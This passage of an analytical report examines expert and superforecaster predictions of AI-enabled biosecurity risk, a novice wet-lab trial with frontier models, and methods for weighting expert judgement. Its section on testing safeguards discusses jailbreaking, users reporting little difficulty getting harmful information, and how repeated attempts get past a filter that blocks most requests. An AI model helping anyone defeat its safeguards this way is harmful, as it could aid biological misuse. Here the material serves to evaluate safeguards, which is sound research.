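The question about safeguards started from a different assumption, that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. This raised the experts' median to 1.25%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts then assumed that three measures were in place:

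- The most capable models had to be proprietary, so that outsiders could not download and modify them.
- Developers had protected the models against jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.
- Major economies required companies that make synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders.

With all three, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. The study's abstract gives 1.5% and 0.4% close together, so a reader could easily mistake 1.5% for the starting point. The safeguards remove 68% of the total risk, or 89% of the risk that AI had added. Someone could quote either percentage as the experts' stated gain, but both come from medians and may not match the reduction any individual expert expected.

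The medians also don't show how widely the answers varied. When the institute later put nearly the same question to a panel of 77 people, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. By comparison, the AI abilities in the first survey raised the median by a factor of five.

Nobody can currently check the safeguard estimate against outcomes, because its conditions don't hold. It isn't true that half of all non-experts can make influenza, and several developers still let anyone download their models. Even if every condition held, the epidemics in question are so rare that, by the formula for failure-free testing, it would take 239 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk was below 1.25%, and longer to show that it was below 0.4%.

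One forecast in the survey could be checked within months. The median respondent thought that no model would match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did. The forecast was at least five years too late, and the generalists made the same mistake as the experts.

### A trial with 153 beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally filter out dangerous requests.

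The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence but used low-risk materials. The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that cannot multiply by itself. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three, as did four of the 77 who also had the models.

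In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict both success rates before the results were known. A direct test of experts' estimates of reliability gains would need the same design. But these forecasters were estimating how much a tool helps its users, which is related to, but different from, how much an assurance technique reduces failures.

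| | People | Internet alone | With AI models as well | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 30 | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts' median | 30 | 10% to 20% | 20% to 40% | | |
| Virologists' median | 17 | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| Median of all forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Assumption used to plan the trial | | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.1 |
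| Result | 153 | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. The ranges in the table follow from the medians Parry and colleagues give for merged groups.

The overall forecast for the internet group was reasonable, since a true success rate of 12% would give a 9% chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people. Chance can't explain the error for the other group. At a true rate of 27%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would happen less than once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would happen about once in 280 trials.

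Whether the forecasters were wrong about the gain depends on whether we measure it in percentage points or as a ratio. Their medians imply a gain of 15 percentage points, which is outside the trial's 95% confidence interval, from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. The medians also imply that the models would slightly more than double the success rate. The trial doesn't rule that out, because Hong and colleagues' 95% range for the ratio is 0.24 to 2.62.

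The virologists' forecasts were furthest from both success rates but implied the smallest ratio, 1.3. Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the trial, including two easier or supplementary ones, and estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing the core tasks. The close match must be partly luck, but someone who already knew how well beginners do without AI might have learned more from the virologists' ratio than from the superforecasters'.

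The trial's planners were more optimistic than the median forecaster, which weakened the experiment. They chose about 75 people per group to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The models may have helped with individual tasks. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that 69% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. The people with models also did slightly better at three of the other four tasks. Hong and colleagues estimate that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

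### Superforecasters and subject experts

The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, but the groups were small and no difference between groups was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues redrew their samples at random many times, the superforecasters' medians stayed lowest and the virologists' highest in more than 75% of repetitions. They call this order robust, which seems too strong if it changed in up to a quarter of repetitions.

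The ranking of individuals is better evidence. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions. Ten of the 15 most accurate people were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts, while no virologists made the top 15. If accuracy were unrelated to group membership, ten or more superforecasters would be in the top 15 only about 2% of the time.

But all 12 questions were about one trial, in which beginners did worse than most people expected. Anyone inclined to give low numbers would probably have scored well on many of them, and superforecasters may have that inclination. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of an earlier forecasting tournament, reports that they generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. Low expectations of AI, which helped forecasters in this trial, hurt them on the virology test, where both groups'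 forecasts were years too late.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes a shortage of people who understand both AI development and a field such as biology, and mentions skilled forecasters as a partial substitute. This is a reason to add superforecasters to a panel of biologists rather than replace the biologists with them. The superforecasters' value also depends on how organisers train them and combine their answers.

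### Why the test and the laboratory gave opposite surprises

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. The two errors are compatible, because a model takes the test alone, while in the laboratory a beginner has to carry out its advice.

Virologists know how hard the test questions were for people, but they can infer little from this about how fast AI models improve. A question that takes a specialist years of training to answer may not be difficult for a model in the same way. In a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), a co-author of the trial reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

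o3's test results don't show that it can help a beginner as much as a virologist could. Experts write test questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner at the bench has to notice that something looks wrong and describe it before the model can help. Hong and colleagues point out that a beginner may also fail to recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. In the trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture.

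The gap between test scores and practical benefit seems to be smaller for work done entirely on a computer, as one would expect. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment with eight sets of computer-based tasks in which beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet.

The trial's main measure also required success at three tasks in the same eight weeks. A forecaster who gave each task an independent 65% chance would get 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 27%, for all three. That happens to be the median forecast. The actual success rates of the people with models were 69% for growing cells, 16% for assembling DNA and 18% for producing the virus. A forecaster could therefore judge the first task almost perfectly and still be far too high overall. (Multiplying the actual rates gives only 2%, less than the 5.2% who succeeded,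 partly because the same people tended to do well at several tasks.)

The virologists' forecast of 30% for the internet group suggests that they also overestimated what untrained people can do in a laboratory without AI. This is probably because they rarely see anyone try without a teacher, and so lack the fair sample of cases that Strigini called for. METR says that novices' ability had been a major point of disagreement before the trial. Hong and colleagues add that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments tested in social science.

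Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without the models became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while participants with the models became less convinced that it had. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An expert who estimates the gain from a tool without having watched people use it may overestimate that gain, as the participants without the models did.

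### When an assumption comes true

The experts in the 2025 survey put the 2028 risk at 0.3%, rising to about 1.5% if a model matched the top virologists. The 77 forecasters answered after a model had done so, yet their median was also 0.3%. They were a different panel and judged a slightly broader event, which also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage, but a fivefold increase should still have been visible.

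A similar mismatch appears within the second survey. The median forecaster expected 27% of the people with models to succeed in 2025 and put the risk of a large outbreak at 0.3%. When Parry and colleagues asked the panel to assume that a repeat in 2026 would find success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, the median risk estimate was 0.7%, even though the assumed success rate with models was no higher than the one the panel had predicted for 2025.

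Perhaps the lower assumed rate for the internet group made AI seem more important. People may also give higher risk estimates when a question draws their attention to a particular danger. In that case, the experts in the 2025 survey may have overestimated both how much risk AI would add and how much safeguards could remove.

Learning the trial's results changed the risk estimates only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable because a large outbreak depends on much more than whether beginners can finish three laboratory tasks.

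### Results from newer models

The trial used mid-2025 models, and METR notes that developers released four new leading models during the trial. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, but nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

The 77 forecasters predicted what such a repeat would find. After learning the 2025 results, they gave median forecasts for people with AI models of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. In another group of 77 people, only five successes, one more than in 2025, would fall inside that range. The narrow range shows that the forecasters agreed, but it is little evidence of their accuracy.

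A reanalysis of the trial suggests that 7% may be too low. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 article on work by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments before assembling them.

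In the group with models, 12 people completed the task, and only 29 had both the right fragments and a suitable method in their last attempt. The original records showed 56 people asking for the right materials, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong fragments and then used them. If all 12 successes came from the 29 people with a workable plan, 41% of them succeeded, compared with 21% by the original count.

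Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had found a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. If the number who completed all three core tasks also doubled, it would be about 10% of the group. This estimate is generous because the people who found a workable plan were probably more capable than the rest.

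Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Leading models match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology and software. One older model also wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA, so a beginner with the right equipment might need less manual skill. However, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

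Better benchmarks might make the practical effects easier to predict. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. It points out that tests built from images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. A $3.4 million grant described in UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* will pay for research on how well benchmark scores track practical ability.

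### Testing what a safeguard achieves

The trial can't show whether the experts were right about safeguards, because the models in it had no safety classifiers. Developers sometimes state what share of dangerous requests their safeguards block, but published comparisons of those figures with later independent tests in biology are hard to find. In the experiment with computer-based tasks, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards. This is a reason for concern, but it is self-reported and doesn't measure how many requests the safeguards blocked.

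A stated success rate and an independent test may also measure different things. Suppose a safeguard blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and an attacker makes 20 attempts that each have an independent 5% chance of getting through. The attacker then has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who counts blocked requests would correctly report a success rate of 95%, while a tester who counts attackers stopped would correctly report 36%. If the safeguard recognises the same request in different words, the attempts are not independent and the tester's figure would be higher.

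A trial like Active Site's could measure the gain more directly by adding a third group that uses the same models with their safeguards switched on. METR says the original trial cost $1.9 million and that adding another model would be straightforward because most costs are fixed. The number of participants would be a bigger obstacle. If 5% of people completed the core tasks without safeguards and the safeguards halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

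They could instead look at a task that more people complete. If safeguards reduced success at growing cells from 69% to the internet group's 55%, about 200 people per group would be enough to detect the drop. But growing cells is a routine skill with many legitimate uses, so a good safeguard might allow help with it while blocking the steps that matter most.

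## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

When experts disagree, someone has to decide how much weight to give each answer. The organisers of the nuclear experiment had this problem when nine assessors trusted a safety function and three didn't. Roger Cooke, a mathematician now retired from Delft University of Technology, developed a method called the Classical Model, which weights experts by their scores on seed questions. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers or will soon know them. Giving more weight to experts who score better is called performance weighting, while equal weighting gives every expert the same weight.

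Analysts have published results from dozens of studies that used the Classical Model, on subjects from volcanoes to food poisoning. These results can be used to check the ranges that experts gave for measurable quantities, but not their estimates of how much an assurance technique improves reliability.

### From three numbers to a weight

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the method, which works as follows:

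1. The organisers write seed questions, usually about ten, in the same form as the questions they really want answered.
2. For every question of both kinds, each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% value. The expert should see a 5% chance that the truth is below the first value, an even chance that it is below the second, and a 5% chance that it is above the third.
3. For each expert, the analyst counts how many true answers to the seed questions fall into each of the four intervals between these values, and calculates a score for statistical accuracy.
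4. The analyst calculates a second score, informativeness, which rewards concentrated estimates.
5. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight. An expert whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight.
6. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

For example, a panel at the US Centers for Disease Control had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

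A calibrated expert should find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in the four intervals. Call these shares p₁ to p₄, and call the shares actually observed s₁ to s₄. With M seed questions:

test statistic = 2M × the sum of sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ) over the four intervals

accuracy score = the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as the test statistic

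The accuracy score is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

For informativeness, the analyst takes the range from the panel's lowest 5% value to its highest 95% value, stretches it if necessary to include the true answer, and usually adds 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of this range that lies in interval k, then for one question:

informativeness = the sum of pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ) over the four intervals

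The expert's score is the average over all the seed questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Halving the width of the estimate therefore roughly doubles the score. (When a range covers several orders of magnitude, analysts use a logarithmic scale.)

Finally:

weight before scaling = accuracy × informativeness if accuracy is at or above the cut-off, and 0 otherwise

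The analyst scales the weights so that they add up to 1. Experts do best in the long run by answering honestly, partly because of the cut-off. The analyst usually sets it at the value that gives the combined answer its best score on the seed questions.

### One expert's score

Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions with the following results.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected number | Actual number | sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ) |
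|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 3 | 0.538 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 3 | −0.122 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 2 | 0.277 |

The last column adds up to 0.531. Multiplying this by 2 × 10 gives a test statistic of about 10.6, which corresponds to an accuracy score of about 0.014. A perfectly calibrated expert would score this low only about 14 times in 1,000, and this expert's 90% ranges contained only five of the ten true answers, so the expert is probably overconfident.

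If this expert has an informativeness of 1.15, the product of the two scores is 0.016. A colleague with an accuracy of 0.83 and an informativeness of 0.55 scores 0.46. Even without a cut-off, the first expert would get about 3% of the weight. Accuracy scores vary far more than informativeness scores, so accuracy largely determines the weights.

The accuracy score is not the probability that the expert is calibrated. It also ignores the size of each miss, so an expert whose range ends just short of the truth scores no better than one whose range misses it by a factor of 100.

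Ten questions are too few to draw fine distinctions between experts. The highest possible accuracy score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a true answer to fall below the 5% value. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts with the same ten ranges. One expert has five true answers on each side of the medians and scores 0.83. The other gives different medians on four questions, all exactly right, but scores only 0.39 because the method counts a true answer equal to the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores that are all above 0.05, and recommend at least 15 questions if there is time.

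The chi-square formula is also an approximation that works poorly with few questions. Adding up the exact probabilities of all results at least as bad as the one in the table gives 0.0095 instead of 0.014, but the difference hardly matters here.

A bigger problem is that many overconfident experts would pass. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, with unbiased medians and misses equally likely on either side, the expert has about a 30% chance of scoring below 0.05 on ten questions. If the ranges contain the truth half the time, that chance rises to about 75%.

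### How experts have scored

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. In these studies, 320 experts, in panels of 4 to 21, each answered 7 to 17 seed questions. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reported that fewer than a third of these experts were statistically accurate.

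Chance can't explain so many failures. If all experts were alike and narrow ranges were their only problem, 90% ranges that contained the truth a little over half of the time would produce about this many failures on ten questions. But biased medians also lower the score, so the ranges may have contained the truth somewhat more often than that.

The best expert on a panel typically had an accuracy score 890,000 times the worst expert's. The ratio is so large because scores fall very quickly as misses accumulate. For example, an expert whose ranges miss the true value on ten out of ten questions, five times too high and five times too low, has an accuracy score of about 1 in 1.8 billion.

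Colson and Cooke scored performance weighting and equal weighting in the 33 studies by multiplying accuracy by informativeness. Performance weighting scored higher in 32 of them, and its score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weighting. But they calculated these scores on the same questions used to set the weights, which gave performance weighting an unfair advantage.

### Questions held back

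A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to weight the experts and the rest to score their combined answer. Colson and Cooke held back about 20% of the questions for scoring, repeated the test for every possible choice of those questions, and averaged the results. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to hold back two.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) later extended the analysis to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions.

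| Result on held-back questions | 33 studies | 49 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which performance weighting did better | 26 | 42 |
| Chance of that many or more if the methods were equally good | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 5.5 million |
| Typical ratio of its combined score to that of equal weighting | 1.44 | 1.63 |

Unless the reanalysis changed some of the earlier results, performance weighting must have won in all 16 of the added studies.

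These wins are on the product of the accuracy and informativeness scores. Performance weighting was more informative but less accurate than equal weighting. In the 33 studies, its informativeness was about double, and its accuracy score was about three quarters as high. In the 49 studies, the average accuracy scores were 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting.

Cooke and colleagues consider this penalty modest because a perfectly accurate assessor would average about 0.5, but it could reflect a serious loss of calibration. If the medians were unbiased and the two held-back questions were independent, 90% ranges that contained the truth 90% of the time would average about 0.56, and ranges that contained it only 75% of the time would average 0.44. However, biased medians would lower the average similarly, and some studies held back more than two questions.

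An organiser who mainly wants calibrated ranges therefore has little reason in these data to prefer performance weighting. Performance weighting does give much narrower ranges, which may be worth the loss of calibration if equally weighted ranges are too wide to support a decision.

The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 questions, and there were 560 ways to hold back three of them. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these cases, and for seven of the eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which questions the analyst held back. The result is therefore better evidence for the general method than for the weights in any one study.

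Researchers had argued for years about how to run such tests. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, removed one seed question at a time and found that performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily have been chance. Cooke (2008) called the issue the most important in Clemen's critique, but has argued that removing single questions biases the test.

To illustrate the bias, suppose one expert says a fair coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their average is correctly 50%. If the analyst holds back one tail as a test, the first expert's record on the remaining flips looks four times as good as the second's. The weighted average then gives tails only a 32% chance, although the flip held back was a tail. Holding back a head causes the same problem in reverse, so the weighted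 average always looks less accurate than it is. Holding back two questions may cause some of the same bias, so part of the accuracy penalty may not be real.

### Averaging the answers

How the analyst averages the experts' answers can matter more than the weights. One simple method averages the experts' 5%, 50% and 95% values separately. If one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, this method gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and contains no value that either thought likely. Averaging the probability distributions instead spreads the probability over both ranges.

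Colson and Cooke report that simply averaging the experts' values produced statistically inaccurate answers in 18 of the 33 studies. On the ground beef question, averaging the 48 experts' medians gave a best estimate of 533, but averaging their distributions, with or without performance weights, gave medians close to the true value of 200.

Cooke and colleagues compared the errors of these best estimates across 570 questions. The average of the medians was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as far as the median of the equally weighted one. The first ratio is a 39% reduction in error, not the 65% they report. Averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights, instead of averaging their medians, reduces the error by 32%, and performance weighting reduces the remaining error by about 12%.

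A panel could therefore get most of this gain without seed questions. The organisers would only have to ask each expert for ranges as well as best estimates, then average the resulting distributions. They still wouldn't know whether the panel was calibrated, which is the other reason for asking seed questions.

### Are the differences between experts real?

An expert could score badly because of tiredness or an unlucky choice of questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers 1,000 times. For each question, each shuffled "expert" received a randomly chosen panel member's answer, which removed any consistent difference between people.

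If the differences between experts were luck, a real panel's average accuracy should be above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. This happened in 20. Experts evidently differ consistently, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that chance may explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

Consistent differences between experts can come from habits as well as knowledge. An expert who always gives narrow ranges will tend to miss the correct answer repeatedly, and shuffling the answers among the experts spreads those misses across the panel.

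Newer work on the same studies found errors that choosing better experts can't fix. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 estimates and found that true answers fell far too often in the extreme low and high parts of the experts' distributions. They also calculated that, in the ice sheet study, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true answers fell, while differences between experts explained less than 2%.

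On one question in that study, the true answer was close to or above the 95% values of 18 of the 20 experts. Weighting the experts differently can't remove much of an error that nearly all of them share. Shared errors could easily occur with assurance techniques, because a profession may hold a belief that nobody has checked, as Basili and Green's engineers did about testing and inspection.

The choice of score matters too, because a popular alternative, the Brier score, can rank a badly calibrated forecaster above a perfectly calibrated one. Nane and Cooke show this with two imaginary weather forecasters who use the same ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, equally often over 1,000 days. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the days with a forecast above 50%. The second gets the better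 Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34, where lower is better.

The Brier score reasonably ranks the second forecaster higher, since that forecaster separates wet days from dry ones much more reliably. But a safety assessor who needs the stated number to be right would prefer the first. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five measures of accuracy on 6,864 estimates from 49 studies and found that they behave differently, so an expert's weight may depend partly on which measure the analyst picks.

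### Knowledge of the subject or skill with probabilities?

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits, mainly because it is hard to measure how much an expert knows. Seed questions may instead favor skill at expressing uncertainty as probabilities. The specialist who understands the system best but has never had to give a 5% value could lose nearly all the weight to a colleague who knows less but gives sensibly wide ranges.

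Cooke objected, in a reply with the same title (2015), that Bolger and Rowe had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe wrote in a rejoinder that only experimental evidence would settle the matter.

In the data, seed scores predict performance on other seed questions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that weighting brings no benefit. But the held-back questions come from the same set as the questions that determine the weights, so they can't show whether a good score carries over to the questions of interest. Those questions are usually harder, and researchers rarely learn the answers. Hanea and Nane describe this carry-over as one of the method's main assumptions.

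Skill with probabilities is also worth rewarding if the aim is a calibrated range. Relying on seed scores is riskier when the panel needs someone to notice a rare cause of failure, because that knowledge may never affect the scores. An experiment could train a random half of the experts in giving ranges and test whether their weights rise more than the quality of their later answers. To judge those answers, researchers would need questions of interest whose answers will soon be known.

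Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shares some of the reservations about seed questions but rejects Bolger and Rowe's argument for giving policymakers a single representation of an uncertain quantity. For the nuclear panel, an analyst could instead report the three doubters' estimates separately. That seems wise whatever weights the analyst uses, because a low weight can hide a serious disagreement.

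### Coral reefs and the limits of weighting

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, tried performance weighting on estimates about the Great Barrier Reef. Their 58 participants, in eight groups, had answered 13 questions about future observations, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would find, then discussed and revised their estimates.

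Only 23 of the 58 participants were statistically accurate. The highest possible accuracy score with 13 questions was 0.93. The best participant scored 0.53, and the whole difference came from one more true value falling outside that participant's ranges.

| Median across the eight groups | Equal weights | Performance weights with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| True values inside the 90% ranges | 85% | 85% |
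| Informativeness | 1.14 | about 1.6 |
| Accuracy × informativeness | 0.41 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

Performance weighting made the typical group's answer more informative without changing its calibration. Some weighted groups gave worse best estimates than the middle-ranked individual. Hemming and colleagues concluded that performance weighting does not guarantee improvement, and that decision-makers have to judge whether it is worth the extra work. Their comparison was biased towards performance weighting, because it used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to score the result.

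They found it hard to write suitable seed questions, even for one of the most closely monitored reefs in the world, because few results would become available within three to six months. Several answers were also zero or close to it, which the method handles poorly. If an expert thinks zero events is the most likely outcome, the 5% and 50% values may both be zero, and the analyst has to separate them artificially. Counts of failures in a reliable system would often cause the same problem.

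### Has any panel judged an assurance technique?

None of the 49 panels judged software review, testing, static analysis or formal verification. The closest panels dealt with human error, safety or the effects of a treatment or measure. The last column below gives Colson and Cooke's ratio of the combined scores on held-back questions. A ratio above 1 means performance weighting did better.

| Subject of the panel | Experts | Seed questions | Ratio |
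|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by flight crews | 5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Measures to remove nitrogen from water entering Chesapeake Bay | 9 | 11 | 2.7 |
| Airport safety | 6 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Surgical repair of obstetric fistula | 8 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Errors by air traffic controllers | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Effectiveness of surgical procedures | 8 | 10 | 0.4 |

This table contains both the highest and the lowest ratios from all 33 studies, so it does not reliably show how well the method would work for a panel on code review or testing. The ratios also cover only the seed questions. A panel's good score on those questions supports its estimate of a treatment's effect only indirectly, because the score does not test that estimate.

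A company with good records could run such a panel on assurance techniques. It could take 20 old modules whose missed defects later came to light, describe each module and its review, and ask engineers from other teams for 5%, 50% and 95% values for the share of defects the review had found. Those would be the seed questions, and the expected share for a new module's review would be the question of interest. The Bosch experiment had the true defect totals but covered only three modules, and each engineer gave a single number for one module. The panel on underwater vehicles judged 54 repairs but agreed on one probability for each, so those probabilities don't show which of the five experts deserved more weight.

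Scoring experts on twenty such modules would still be weak evidence of their skill at other kinds of question. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of estimate transfers to another. They cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Engineers who give excellent ranges for the share of defects found could therefore be poor judges of whether two safeguards will fail together.

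## Group discussion, training and panels of language models

Weighting can only choose among answers that experts have already given. Organisers can also try to improve the answers by letting experts discuss them, changing how they ask the questions, or training the experts beforehand. Researchers have tested all three approaches against known answers, but mostly with quantities such as coral bleaching or program size. The evidence therefore concerns related judgements, not estimates of reliability gains or failure probabilities.

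### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It works in rounds:

1. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately gives an estimate with written reasons.
2. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the estimates and reasons, including the reasons for unusual answers.
3. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle.

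*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed earlier experiments and found that Delphi groups beat the combined answers of people working separately in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. If the methods were equally good, then excluding ties, Delphi would win at least 12 of 14 comparisons less than 1% of the time, but at least five of six about 11% of the time. Its advantage over ordinary discussion is therefore much less certain. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. Counts of wins also don't show whether anyone's probabilities were calibrated.

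Experts' answers tend to move closer together between rounds without necessarily becoming more accurate. Suppose three assessors estimate a failure probability at 0.001, 0.002 and 0.05, and the third is right. If they all settle on 0.002, the panel's estimate is too low by a factor of 25.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has no such pressure to agree. The experts answer privately, see one another's anonymous estimates, and discuss the evidence and the meaning of each question. Then each expert gives a second private estimate, and the organisers average these second estimates.

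Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, report how this worked in the Great Barrier Reef study. They randomly assigned 76 people to the eight groups, and 58 completed both rounds. In this analysis, the ranges should have contained the truth 80% of the time.

In the median group, the averaged ranges contained nine of the 13 true values (69%) before the discussion and ten (77%) after it, although the ranges were no wider. A perfectly calibrated group would capture nine or fewer about a quarter of the time. No control group revised its answers without discussion, so thinking again might have helped as much.

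The evidence that discussion improved accuracy is somewhat better. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. Some of them had made a mistake or misread a question. One participant changed a prediction of 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per survey tow to 0.6 during the discussion, and the true figure was 0.14. Discussion could also clear up misunderstandings in estimates of reliability gains, since one expert may be estimating the reduction in defects while another is estimating the reduction in failures.

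Averaging made the best estimates more accurate, but it did not improve calibration. In the first round, the median individual and the median group both captured 69% of the true values. Combining the estimates of all 58 people also captured 69%, so the larger panel was no better calibrated.

### Agreeing on one distribution

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, to produce a single distribution that the whole group accepts. A session usually goes as follows:

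1. A facilitator teaches the experts the necessary probability and gives them a practice question.
2. The experts describe their knowledge, their evidence and any personal interest in the result.
3. Each expert privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, the median and the quartiles, which together with the median divide the probability into four equal parts.
4. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's values, and the group discusses the differences.
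5. The group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator explains what the agreed curve implies, and the group adjusts it if necessary.

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, tested a slightly modified version with three specialists in motor neurone disease. The specialists answered ten questions whose answers the organisers knew, first alone and then as a group.

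| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weighting | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Performance weighting | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

Williams and colleagues interpret SHELF's logarithmic and quadratic scores as a sign of better calibration. But both scores also reward narrow distributions, and SHELF's tended to be narrower than those from averaging. With three experts and ten questions, we can't tell whether the group pooled its knowledge or its members made one another overconfident. On two of the questions, every expert and every method overestimated the answer, so discussion did not remove the shared error.

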